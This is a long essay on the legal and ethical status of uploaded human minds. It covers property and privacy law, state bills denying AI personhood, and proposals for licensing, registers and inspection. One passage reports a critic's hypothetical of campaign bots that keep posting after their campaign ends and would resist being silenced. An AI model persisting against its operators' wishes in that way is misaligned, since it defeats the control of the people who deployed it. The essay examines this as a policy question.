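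Moore sued for conversion, the civil wrong of interfering with another person's property. The majority rejected the claim because Moore had not expected to keep his cells, state law required the eventual destruction of human tissue after scientific use, and the patented line was legally distinct from the cells in his body. Conversion also makes every later possessor liable, even one who knew nothing of the original wrong, so the judges worried that laboratories would have to check the consent behind each sample they received. They thought only the legislature should impose such a duty.

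The woman has a better case than Moore on several of these points. She paid for storage because she expected to keep the scan, and rules for disposing of tissue don't apply to a computer file. Moore had also compared his cells to a name or a face, which California courts already protected. The majority answered that the proteins his doctors wanted are the same in everybody, but that answer would fail against her because nobody else's scan is like hers.

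The company could respond that its software and labour had made the finished model a different thing from her brain, much as the cell line differed from Moore's spleen. It could add that copying a file leaves the file where it was, whereas conversion requires interference with ownership or possession. A court could reasonably decide either way, because the majority in Moore declined to hold that removed cells can never be property, unlike the fictional courts in "Lena", which ruled out all control by the person scanned. The outcome would matter most for the buyer, who could be liable for conversion even if he honestly believed the sale was lawful.

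Justice Allen Broussard, who disagreed with the majority on property, pointed out that the university could certainly have sued for conversion if a rival company had stolen the cells from its laboratory. The majority's rule might produce the same odd result for scans, with the storage company having a property claim against a burglar and the woman having none against the storage company.

Moore did win on consent. The court held that a doctor must disclose any research or financial interest that might affect his medical judgment, and that a patient who wasn't told can sue. Golde objected that using cells already removed could not harm the patient's medical interests. The court agreed, but only for a doctor who had no plans to use the cells until after removing them. So if the clinic that scanned the woman had already arranged to sell her file when she signed the form, she could probably sue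 it. If the storage company thought of selling the file ten years later, this part of the judgment wouldn't help her. The duty also rests on physicians, so the researcher, the university and the two companies in Moore's case could be liable only through Golde's actions.

The majority thought that disclosure before the operation protected patients well enough. This is plausible for cells, because nothing that happens to them in a dish can hurt anyone. But the worst harm from a scan may happen decades after the patient signs the consent form, to an instance that was never the clinic's patient.

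### What the Lacks estate has recovered

Lacks's estate later sued for unjust enrichment, which doesn't require owning the cells. The claim allows someone to recover a benefit that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep. The estate settled with Thermo Fisher in 2023. In 2024 it sued Novartis for all its net profits from HeLa, and the two settled in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* (2026) reported a third settlement, with Viatris, that March. All the terms are confidential.

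The case against Ultragenyx, which uses HeLa cells to make gene therapies, has gone furthest in court and was still open in March 2026. Judge Deborah Boardman refused to dismiss it in 2024. Pharmaphorum's *Judge says Ultragenyx must face Henrietta Lacks estate suit* reports that she called her ruling "one modest conclusion", that the company's liability is plausible if the estate's allegations are true. In the U.S. District Court's *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc* (2025), she again refused to end the case early and denied the company permission to appeal immediately. Settlements create no precedent, so it remains uncertain whether a company must pay for cells that somebody else took seventy years ago.

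A claim like this would suit a woman whose trained upload was earning money for a firm, but it would achieve little against someone who keeps a copy at home and has made no profit to hand over. Even if the claim fully succeeded, the copies would stay where they are, just as laboratories still grow Lacks's cells although three companies have paid her family.

An institution entrusted with bodies is a closer comparison for the storage company. ABC News reported in August 2026 that Harvard Medical School would pay $53 million to settle a class action after its former morgue manager illegally sold human remains (*Harvard agrees to $53M settlement over body parts stolen*). A custodian with money may therefore have to pay for what an employee sells, which gives companies a good reason to guard scans but does nothing about a buyer nobody has found.

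### Neural data and the difference between activity and structure

Colorado added neural data to its privacy act in 2024, and California's equivalent took effect in January 2025. Both laws define neural data as information from measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system. Legislators had headsets and implants in mind. California's law excludes anything inferred from information that isn't neural.

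California's definition of neural data refers to "activity," so it might largely exclude a brain scan, even though a scan could reveal more about a person than any other file. Recordings of the woman's neurons firing while she was alive would be neural data. But a connectome made from microscope images records structure, and a preserved brain has no activity to measure. If software then predicts from the connectome how her neurons would fire, the prediction is probably an inference of the kind California excludes.

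Colorado's law has a wider category, biological data, which includes the body's properties and composition as well as its activity. But the law covers biological and neural data only if someone uses them, or intends to use them, to identify a person. The company could argue that it sold the scan to be run, and that nobody needed the scan to identify her.

She would still have the ordinary rights over personal information. The scan relates to an identifiable person, so in California she could ask a business covered by the act to delete it and to pass the request on to whoever bought it. These rights are weak here. The acts regulate businesses above certain sizes, not private buyers. Only public officials can enforce Colorado's act. California's lets individuals sue over certain data breaches, but a deliberate sale probably doesn't count as one. Both acts protect living residents, so an executor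 might have no claim.

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and complained that the company kept recordings of his brain on its servers. Emotiv argued that it used only anonymised data for research, but in August 2023 the Chilean Supreme Court ordered it to delete his data. The judges held that research needs its own express consent, separate from any agreement to use the product.

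That reasoning fits the woman's case, since she agreed only to storage. A Chilean court would have to stretch the wording to cover a map of inactive tissue, but the judges might rely on the protection of mental integrity in the same article of the constitution. The order would also work much better against Emotiv, which has a business to protect, than against an anonymous buyer.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It concerns the structure of the nervous system as well as its activity, so it covers a brain scan more easily than the American statutes do. The recommendation is not binding, so the woman could not sue under it, but it might lead a government to write a better definition.

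All these rules treat the copy as data about the woman, and their main remedy is erasure. A court order to delete everything derived from her scan would require the buyer to delete the running instance too. An instance in agony might welcome that, but one that had lived quietly for five years would lose its life because someone else had won a privacy case.

### Laws against imitating a voice or a face

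Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their name, likeness and voice. A simulated voice is also protected if listeners can readily identify whose it is. The act also applies to people who distribute software whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. Musicians wanted protection from programs that imitate singers, but the act's wording could also cover a stolen upload that speaks like the person who was scanned.

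California passed two narrower laws that took effect in 2025. One covers contract terms that let an employer use a person's digital replica for work she would have done herself. Such a term is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated for her. The other restricts replicas of dead people in films and recordings for seventy years after death. It applies only if the person's voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, so it would protect an actor's estate but not most people's.

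Both Californian laws define a digital replica as a realistic electronic version of someone's voice or appearance. They would not cover a copy of an accountant that filled in tax returns in a stranger's office without using her voice or showing her face, even if it used everything she knows.

They also concern what other people see and hear. The wrong is the public mistaking the imitation for the original, or someone profiting from it, and neither happens when a holder keeps a copy to himself. If he published recordings, the woman could seek damages and a court order to stop him. In Tennessee, the court could also order the offending materials destroyed, which might include the instance.

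Laws on the use of a person's voice and face give the copy no rights, because they treat it as the imitation. Only the person who was scanned can consent, so if she licensed her voice and face, the copy could not legally object to the performances it had to give. If the copy managed to record a plea for help, the voice in the recording would legally belong to her.

### States that deny personhood to software

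An instance could sue in its own name only if it were a legal person, meaning something that can hold legal rights and duties. Corporations qualify, and ships do for some purposes. No court has recognised a computer program as a person, and several American states have recently tried to prevent courts from doing so.

Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) gives the full text, which is two sentences long. One sentence denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and the other preserves the status of corporations and similar bodies. The first draft excluded "animals". The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, introduced a new version six days later, apparently because that word also covers humans.

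Nobody made a similar correction for uploads, and the law doesn't define artificial intelligence. A lawyer for an instance could argue that its intelligence is a woman's and that only the hardware is artificial. The state would reply that a computer is an inanimate object whatever runs on it. One senator told his colleagues that he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count," which suggests that legislators had ordinary machines in mind when they voted. For that reason, the state would probably win.

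Utah's 2024 law forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for a long list of things, including artificial intelligence, weather, plants and astronomical objects. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, said the bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it." An upload's lawyer could use that remark, since the parties would be disputing whether an upload is a human being. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, has challenged the law in state court as unconstitutional. *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding “Personhood” for Nonhuman Intelligences* reports that the group reads the law as excluding every entity outside the species *Homo sapiens*. A mind without a body would struggle to qualify under that reading.

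Ohio's proposal leaves much less room for argument. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning, and produce outputs by any computational method. An upload clearly fits. Its lawyer might say that an emulation actually has these functions rather than simulating them, but a judge is unlikely to base a decision on a distinction that matters mainly to neuroscientists. The bill declares all such systems nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state."

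The bill's definition of an owner is worse for a stolen copy. It covers anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" the system, even if they obtained it dishonestly, so the man with the spare room would be the instance's owner. The bill would hold him responsible for harm the instance did to others and, in some circumstances, require him to keep it under proper control. It would place no duty on him concerning harm he did to the instance. Also under the bill, if the woman's husband had married her upload after her death, the marriage would be void.

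Ohio's *House Bill 469* is not law. The Ohio House of Representatives lists three committee hearings on it, the last in November 2025, and it was still in committee the following spring. An AI safety group was among its supporters, and the technology industry association TechNet opposed it.

Counts of similar laws elsewhere differ. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a longer survey, found bills in twelve states and four that had passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's as pending in June. Liebman doesn't count North Dakota, because its legislature removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

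### Reasons for and against these laws

Nichols told Idaho's legislators that personhood for rivers, animals and machines would make the legislators' own rights "coequal" with those of things. Farming interests had raised the issue with her because they feared that livestock would gain legal rights. She conceded that nobody in Idaho was seeking such rights and called her bill proactive. Her examples from other states included an orangutan that kept its legal personhood when it arrived in Florida, and a planned robot brothel in Texas whose machines were to have workers' rights. Liebman considers the stories used to promote these laws apocryphal.

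Supporters of the newer bills have better arguments. They want a human being or a company to be liable for any harm software causes, and they fear that firms would use a program with legal personality to avoid that liability. Some also cite religious belief or the safety of children who grow attached to chatbots. Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, told a reporter that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

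None of these reasons was about uploads. The liability concern applies to them only weakly, because an adult's upload could understand its duties and answer for its acts much as the adult did. The comparison with a hammer fails, at least for anyone who thinks an upload might feel.

Critics object that a vote can't settle whether a machine is conscious. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds that existing law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm, so a ban on personhood isn't needed to achieve this. The Regulatory Review slightly overstates the problem when it says the laws close the question permanently, since a later legislature can repeal them. But a judge faced with a suffering upload before then could not wait for a repeal.

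Liebman objects that the laws make no sense as accounts of what a legal person is. On the dominant theory, a legal person is anything the law gives rights or duties, regardless of biology, which is how corporations qualify. When an Idaho senator asked why a company could be a person if an animal couldn't, Nichols replied only that companies would keep their status. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* also finds it inconsistent that the same states have adopted laws treating embryos as people. Some defend the embryo laws by pointing to what an embryo could become. An upload would already have an adult's memories and wishes, and would come from someone the law had treated as a person all her life.

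A state can deny uploads personhood and still outlaw cruelty to them. A dog is not a legal person, but its owner commits a crime by torturing it, because the law can place a duty on the owner without giving the dog a right to sue. Idaho's statute would allow the legislature to protect uploads in the same way. Existing cruelty laws would not protect them, because those laws cover living animals. Ohio's bill would make protection harder, because it is hard to prosecute someone for hurting a thing that the state has declared unable to feel.

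### Muzyka's argument that courts would recognise an upload

Kamil Muzyka expected courts to be more generous. *The Right to be Uploaded* (Muzyka, 2013) considers several ways the law could classify an upload. If it were property, its owner could run, pause, reset or delete it at will. The law could instead protect it from desecration, like human remains, but a family might then keep it indefinitely and switch it on for birthdays. Giving it some rights without personhood would prohibit harmful alterations but leave it with a status much like that of livestock. The law could also recognize it as a person.

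Muzyka gives two reasons to expect the last. The first, made half in jest, is that anyone rich enough to be uploaded can also afford lawyers to prove that the box contains a human being. The second builds on existing law, under which people remain human whatever their deformities or brain damage, and however many artificial parts they have. He argues that if a prosthetic arm counts as part of the body, an artificial brain should too, and that whoever it sustains is still a human being who needs a prosthetic body.

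This works best for a single upload that takes over when the original dies. The upload could then keep her property and debts, and there would be no inheritance to settle. It works less well when the original is alive, because a copy in someone else's house doesn't replace any part of her. Muzyka suggests three arrangements for this case. The upload could stay paused until she dies, or spend three to five years under her guardianship before becoming independent. Or the law could immediately treat it as a separate adult with her surname, like a fully grown child. The third is best for a stolen copy, because under the first two its freedom would depend on the original's death or on a guardian who may not know it exists.

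Muzyka also reports the main objection, that a human being has a body and is born of human parents. He thought most lawyers of the time accepted it. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that reflect a similar view. His point about lawyers applies only to uploads with money. A stolen copy has none, and it cannot call a lawyer unless its holder allows it.

Someone outside could petition for the upload's release, as animal advocates have done for captive elephants. In 2022, New York's highest court rejected such a petition for an elephant called Happy. Courts hearing these cases have repeatedly said that the question belongs to legislatures, which Liebman finds hard to accept after seeing how the legislatures of Idaho and Utah dealt with it. An upload would be more persuasive than an elephant because it could tell the judge that it wanted to leave. But the petition would have to name a place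 and a captor, and the woman knows about her upload only because an employee talked.

| Claim | Who may bring it | What it can achieve | Could it stop an instance from suffering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the storage contract | The original or her executor | Money from the company | No, because the buyer is not a party |
| Conversion of the scan | The original, if a court accepts that she owns it | Damages, or possibly return of the file, even from an innocent buyer | Possibly, if the buyer is known and the court makes him give up every copy |
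| Undisclosed interest at the time of scanning | The original, against the clinic | Damages | No |
| Unjust enrichment | The original or her estate | A share of the profits | Only by making a commercial use unprofitable |
| Privacy and neural data law | The original, or public officials on her behalf | Deletion by a company covered by the law | Perhaps, by deleting the instance |
| Digital replica law | The original, and in some cases her heirs | Damages and an end to publication | Rarely, and not if the holder publishes nothing |
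| Petition for release as a person | Somebody acting for the instance | Freedom from the holder | Yes, but no court has granted one to software, and Idaho and Utah forbid recognising AI as a person |

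## Proposals for regulating the copying and running of minds

Existing law gives the original person a few claims against companies but offers almost no protection to a copy in private hands. Philosophers have proposed rules for digital minds, a term that can include uploads as well as AI systems whose interests matter for their own sake. Most had mainly AI in mind, and few explain how anyone would find a copy that its holder was hiding.

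### Bostrom and Shulman's propositions

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) offers the widest set of rules, presented as tentative claims. Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They also think that both the original developer and anyone who causes a particular instance to exist must consider that instance's welfare. Someone who runs a stolen scan would therefore have duties to the instance, even though somebody else made the file.

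Bostrom and Shulman also propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. A stolen copy would then have the same moral status as the original. Equal status need not mean equal treatment, though. They suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power, so that nobody gains by producing them. This is defensible for votes, but it couldn't justify giving the copies less protection from harm, because that would punish them for their holder's crime.

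Bostrom and Shulman oppose creating suffering minds for entertainment. They would still allow a contented digital actor to play a character in agony, unless the actor imagined the character so fully that it became a second mind that suffered.

Copying minds needs separate rules because it is fast and cheap, and because a company that makes minds may not love them as a parent would. In a country with ten million voters, a party could match the whole electorate by running ten million copies of one loyal supporter. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that such a country would have to change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Copying could similarly multiply the number of recipients of a guaranteed income for everyone. Bostrom and Shulman also propose preventing anyone from creating minds that are unlikely to have good enough lives.

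Bostrom and Shulman hold that a mind capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but they doubt that consent is enough. If one unusually compliant person agrees to bad conditions, employers can fill a whole industry with copies of that person, and every worker in it will have agreed. Requiring each worker's consent would not prevent this, because the harm comes from employers' choice of whom to copy. Bostrom and Shulman also mention a safeguard against harmful editing, in which an earlier saved state of a mind reviews the changes and can veto them.

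Their most demanding proposal concerns enforcement. Society would need to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including by monitoring privately owned computers. They compare the task to protecting children from abuse at home, and say that software piracy could amount to kidnapping. To limit the loss of privacy, they suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would search the whole machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memory of the search. Anyone could read its source code to check how it worked.

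This would spare innocent owners much embarrassment. But an inspector running on a suspect's computer would be another instance under his control, and he could pause it or give it false data about what is on his disk. It would have to run on separate hardware that the owner could not alter, and somebody would have to bring that hardware to every machine. Bostrom and Shulman also concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

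An online critic thought the list relied too much on human rights. The critic argued that ideas such as consent and exploitation developed among creatures that evolved to resent coercion, whereas developers shape what an AI wants. In the critic's example, an election campaign trains bots to argue on social media, and the bots keep posting after the campaign loses. Because their training rewarded only persuasive posts, being silenced might feel to them like suffocation. In the critic's view, the problem would be that people had built something with goals they no longer wanted it to have, so freedom of speech would be the wrong way to think about the conflict.

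One of the two authors replied that the list was a working outline from an abandoned book and was meant to cover many possible futures. He guessed that analogies with familiar cases work poorly in this area, but thought reasoning from first principles might be at least as unreliable.

The criticism barely applies to an unaltered upload, which has the needs of the human it came from. It applies better to Emma, whose makers trained her to enjoy doing people's taxes, because suddenly freeing her from that work might distress her.

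Bostrom and Shulman considered it premature to call for government regulation. They expected no significant regulation without dramatic advances, such as almost human-like personal assistants. AI has since come much closer to this, but nobody has uploaded a person.

### Chomanski's competing protectors

Chomanski treats the vulnerability of emulations as a problem of institutional design. In his story of Balthasar and the implant, whether such power is acceptable depends on how likely it is to be abused, so one scientist's good intentions are not enough. The rules have to make it worthwhile for selfish people to behave well. He rejects both complete freedom, which would let cruel people dominate others, and a total ban, which would give up any benefits and might encourage black markets.

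The obvious system would license people who create emulations, monitor them and punish abuse. Chomanski objects that the officials would be as selfish and ignorant as everyone else. Interest groups could capture the licensing body, and most voters would know too little about uploads to notice. He cites studies finding that mandatory reporting and investigations by child protective services had no effect on children's wellbeing. He also finds little solid evidence that the boards that review research on human subjects protect those subjects.

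He would prefer uploads to have several protectors to choose from. An upload with an income could pay a private agency for security and switch to another if the service was poor. Rival agencies would look for badly treated uploads because each one was a potential customer. Uploads might also choose their citizenship, and countries would then compete for their taxes by treating them well.

Poor results from public agencies don't show that private ones would do better, and Chomanski calls his solutions schematic. His solutions also depend on uploads having money to spend. If competition pushes wages down to the cost of hardware, as Hanson expects, even a free upload could afford little protection.

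The scheme works less well when a holder joins no agency and keeps a single instance at home, because the instance has no income, can't contact an agency and can't move abroad. Chomanski replies that secrecy would hinder any system, that making emulations takes staff who may talk, and that agencies might detect hidden laboratories by their energy use. This is a reasonable answer for laboratories, but someone running a stolen scan at home needs no staff.

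Chomanski suggests that people whose uploads would still be the same person could hire an agency before being scanned. The agency would then have a paying customer and a duty to search for stolen copies. But customers could not tell a diligent agency from an idle one, since both would usually report that they had found nothing, so competition would not improve the service. An agency that did find a copy would also need legal power to enter the home of someone who had never accepted its rules. Giving it that power would bring back much of the central authority Chomanski wants to avoid.

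Chomanski's suggestion for emulated animals would be more useful here. Since they can't sign contracts, he would let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. A captive human upload can't hire a lawyer either, and the reward might persuade a thief's former friend or colleague to come forward. He admits that plaintiffs would profit from abuse, and hopes that liability insurers would limit the temptation.

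### Metzinger's moratorium

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a global ban before anyone can create such minds. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) proposes banning research until 2050 if it aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons, and that artificial minds could add to it enormously and irreversibly. He considers it unethical to take so large a risk when nobody has a theory of consciousness or suffering good enough to calculate it. Governments could end the ban early or extend it as knowledge improved, and he wants funding for research that would improve it.

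Metzinger proposes four conditions that any system must meet to suffer:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own.
3. Some of its states have negative value for it, meaning that it wants them to end.
4. It cannot experience its self-model as a mere model, and so cannot detach itself from the pain.

Reliably blocking any one of these four conditions would prevent suffering. That may be possible for an AI designed from scratch, but an uploaded human mind would meet all four if it was conscious at all. Removing one would change the mind that the emulation was supposed to reproduce.

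Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, objects that Metzinger makes a category error by assigning the capacity to suffer, a property of living creatures, to imaginary machines, and then demands real action on that basis. Krzanowski agrees with him only on a general warning against uncontrolled AI development. But Krzanowski misreads Metzinger as claiming that every conscious system suffers, when Metzinger describes several kinds that could not. The objection is also weaker for uploads than for other machines, because an upload is modelled on a brain that could certainly suffer.

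The scope of the ban is a more serious problem. One reader complained that Metzinger never lists which research he would forbid. An attempt to upload a person would clearly count, but a fly simulation might count only if its makers believed flies could be conscious. The same reader thought Metzinger neglected the happy minds that a ban would prevent. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) supports a narrower policy of halting or slowing research that directly aims at conscious AI. It argues that countries are unlikely to race to break such a ban because the benefits of conscious AI are unclear. The benefits of uploading are much clearer to a dying person, or to an employer who wants a thousand copies of a good accountant, so a ban on uploading would be harder to maintain.

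Metzinger also acknowledges that the research needed to understand suffering might create the first machine that suffers, and that the results could help malicious people cause suffering more effectively. He distrusts the institutions that would have to enforce a ban. He served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and says the group removed the risk of artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because of industry lobbyists. He concludes that scientists must find a solution themselves, but scientists cannot impose a global ban. In a later article in *Applied ethics*, Metzinger (2025) urges caution and humility but does not repeat his call for a ban.

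A moratorium on research would be better than any later rule at protecting people whose brains haven't been scanned yet. It wouldn't protect existing scans, because it wouldn't cover someone who runs a stolen copy at home.

### The case for governing digital minds

A milder alternative is for laboratories to restrain themselves. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) propose five principles covering research aims and procedures, knowledge sharing, and public communication. They want organisations to commit to such principles voluntarily and publicly, including organisations that don't study consciousness, because these might create it by accident. For uploads, the rules on sharing knowledge would matter most, because a scan can leak from any laboratory that receives it.

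The blog post *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues for laws on digital minds, which it defines as AI systems, though many of its arguments also apply to uploads. It argues that beings that matter for their own sake deserve legal protection from abuse, as children and refugees do. Prices won't reflect the suffering of a mind that has no say in the sale. Companies that treat minds well may lose business to those that don't, unless the law binds them all. A company might also make its minds look happy without making them happy.

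The author claims only that such governance should exist someday, leaves open when it should begin, and considers none of the ten arguments decisive. The author also suggests that the best early governance might be minimal and focus on preventing the creation of digital minds, because granting them full rights too soon could harm people and provoke a backlash.

### Licences, registers and limits on copies

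A licensing law would require official approval to scan a brain or store a scan. An archive might have to keep its files offline, require two employees to authorise each copy, and carry enough insurance to cover the damage from a leak. This would make scanning more expensive and give the state a list of everyone scanned. It could also stop people from keeping their own scans at home. Licences would work against careless companies, but thieves would ignore them, and a dishonest employee of a licensed archive could evade the rules.

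A register would record every running instance, along with its scan, its location and the person responsible for it. Inspectors could then treat any unregistered instance as illegal without having to prove that it was suffering. However, the holders the register is most meant to catch would not register their instances. The register would also severely reduce uploads' freedom, because the state would always know where they were, and a hostile government could use the list to round them up. Thieves who broke into it would learn where to find valuable scans.

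A limit on copies would need a register to count them. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* gives a good reason for a limit, which is that a state can protect only so many minds. If one inspector could look after 1,000 instances, 10,000 inspectors could protect ten million, and a large company could run more than that as soon as it had the hardware. But a limit would restrict an upload's freedom to copy itself, and a strict one might forbid backups.

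The number of instances would also be the wrong thing to limit, because a holder allowed ten could run them all at a hundred times normal speed and produce as much subjective time as a thousand at normal speed. A limit on total subjective time would be better, but even this would not stop someone from torturing a single copy.

### A right to leave or be paused

This rule would let an instance demand a transfer to another host or ask its holder to pause it. The instance would need a private way to contact someone outside, a host to take it in and money for its computing. Employers would lose workers they had paid to train, and taxpayers might have to support uploads that couldn't earn a living. The rule would intrude little on anyone's privacy, and it would help an upload whose relatives control its account or whose employer has let its debts grow.

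A pause takes little effort but leaves the file with the holder, who could restart the instance from a state saved before it asked to stop. With a transfer, the holder could send one instance to safety and secretly keep a copy. A holder could also evade the rule completely just by cutting the outside line.

### Large sites and hosting companies

Inspecting large computing sites would require a list of them, meters on their power supply and staff who could recognise an emulation. Inspectors would see some of the business and medical data of innocent customers, and encryption could prevent them from seeing anything useful. Inspection suits companies that run thousands of copies, since they can't easily hide a data centre. It would miss holders whose machines draw less power than the threshold for inspection.

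The law could require companies that rent out computers to check their customers' identities, refuse to run unregistered instances and report suspicious programs. This would end anonymous renting, and some companies might drop lawful customers out of caution. A holder could avoid these checks by renting in a country without them, hijacking other people's machines or buying his own.

### Criminal penalties

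To convict someone of abusing a running copy of a mind, a prosecutor would need records of what was done to it, and perhaps a court willing to accept that software can suffer. Unauthorised possession would be easier to prove, because the file itself would be the evidence. Banning it would also let the police act before anyone ran the file.

Such a law could catch people who meant no harm, such as the buyer of a second-hand drive or a journalist investigating a leak, so it should apply only to those who know what they have. It would also need an exception for rescuers. If possession carried as heavy a penalty as torture, the law would give someone who already held a mind no further reason not to torture it. He might also delete his victims to destroy the evidence if the police arrived. A much lighter sentence for surrendering an instance unharmed would give him a reason not to, though the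 law would still miss holders whom nobody suspects.

### When inspecting large sites is enough

Whether a state can regulate instances without inspecting private homes depends on how much hardware and electricity an instance needs. Suppose that a holder can draw two kilowatts at home unnoticed and that inspectors visit only sites drawing at least one megawatt. The table shows how much subjective time each amount of power could produce in a year, assuming that an instance can run as slowly as the available power requires.

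| Power for one instance at normal speed | Subjective time per year at home | Subjective time per year at a site just under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | 53 minutes | 18 days |
| 20 kilowatts | 5 weeks | 50 years |
| 2 kilowatts | 1 year | 500 years |
| 20 watts, like a human brain | 100 years | 50,000 years |

In the first row, inspecting large sites would catch nearly everything that mattered. In the third row, a private holder could keep one person captive around the clock, and inspectors would have to enter ordinary homes to find him. If computers became twice as efficient every two years, getting from the first row to the third would take about 27 years. A government that relied on inspecting large sites would therefore have some time to prepare, but it would eventually need another policy.

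The price of hardware could extend that period, because running an instance slowly reduces the electricity it uses but not the memory it needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that an instance would need ten thousand terabytes, which would cost 150,000 dollars at 15 dollars a terabyte. That would deter most private holders, but not a rich one. Lowering the threshold for inspection would also help for a while, but inspectors would have to search more and more small businesses.

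### A stolen scan on a home machine abroad

Suppose a woman's scan sits in a licensed archive in a country that has adopted all seven tools. A technician copies it and sells the copy to a man in a country that has adopted none. By then an instance needs only two kilowatts, so he runs one at normal speed in his house and never connects the computer to a network.

| Tool | Where it could act | Where it fails |
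|---|---|---|
| Licences | The archive's two-person rule might stop the technician, or its logs might expose him | Once the file has left the archive |
| Register | It shows that no instance of her should be running in that house | Nobody abroad has to consult it |
| Right to leave or be paused | Nowhere | The instance cannot reach anyone who would enforce it |
| Inspection of large sites | Nowhere | The house uses far too little power |
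| Duties on hosting companies | A host might notice the file if the technician sent it unencrypted | The buyer rents nothing |
| Criminal penalties | Police can arrest the technician and question him about the buyer | The buyer has broken no law where he lives |
| Limit on copies | It might have made her scan less useful to lawful employers | One instance is enough for him |

Nearly all the measures that work apply before the sale or act through the technician. If the technician confesses, police in his country will know the buyer's name but may be unable to have a buyer abroad extradited, because countries usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places. Bostrom and Shulman also prefer countries to act together, but their reason is that strict rules in one country could leave its developers unable to compete.

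Chomanski worries that countries might define abuse narrowly to attract research on emulations, and he isn't sure how to prevent it. Countries do have that incentive with data centres, which bring in money. But a man who keeps one captive upload in his house brings in nothing, so his government would give up very little by making possession a crime and agreeing to search when another country supplied good evidence. A treaty limited to these two commitments might be much easier to negotiate than one on working conditions for uploads.

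If officers unplugged the computer to seize it as evidence, the instance would lose everything since its last saved state. They should first save its current state, then let an independent guardian start it somewhere safe and ask what it wants. They would also have to look for other copies, including any stored outside the house.
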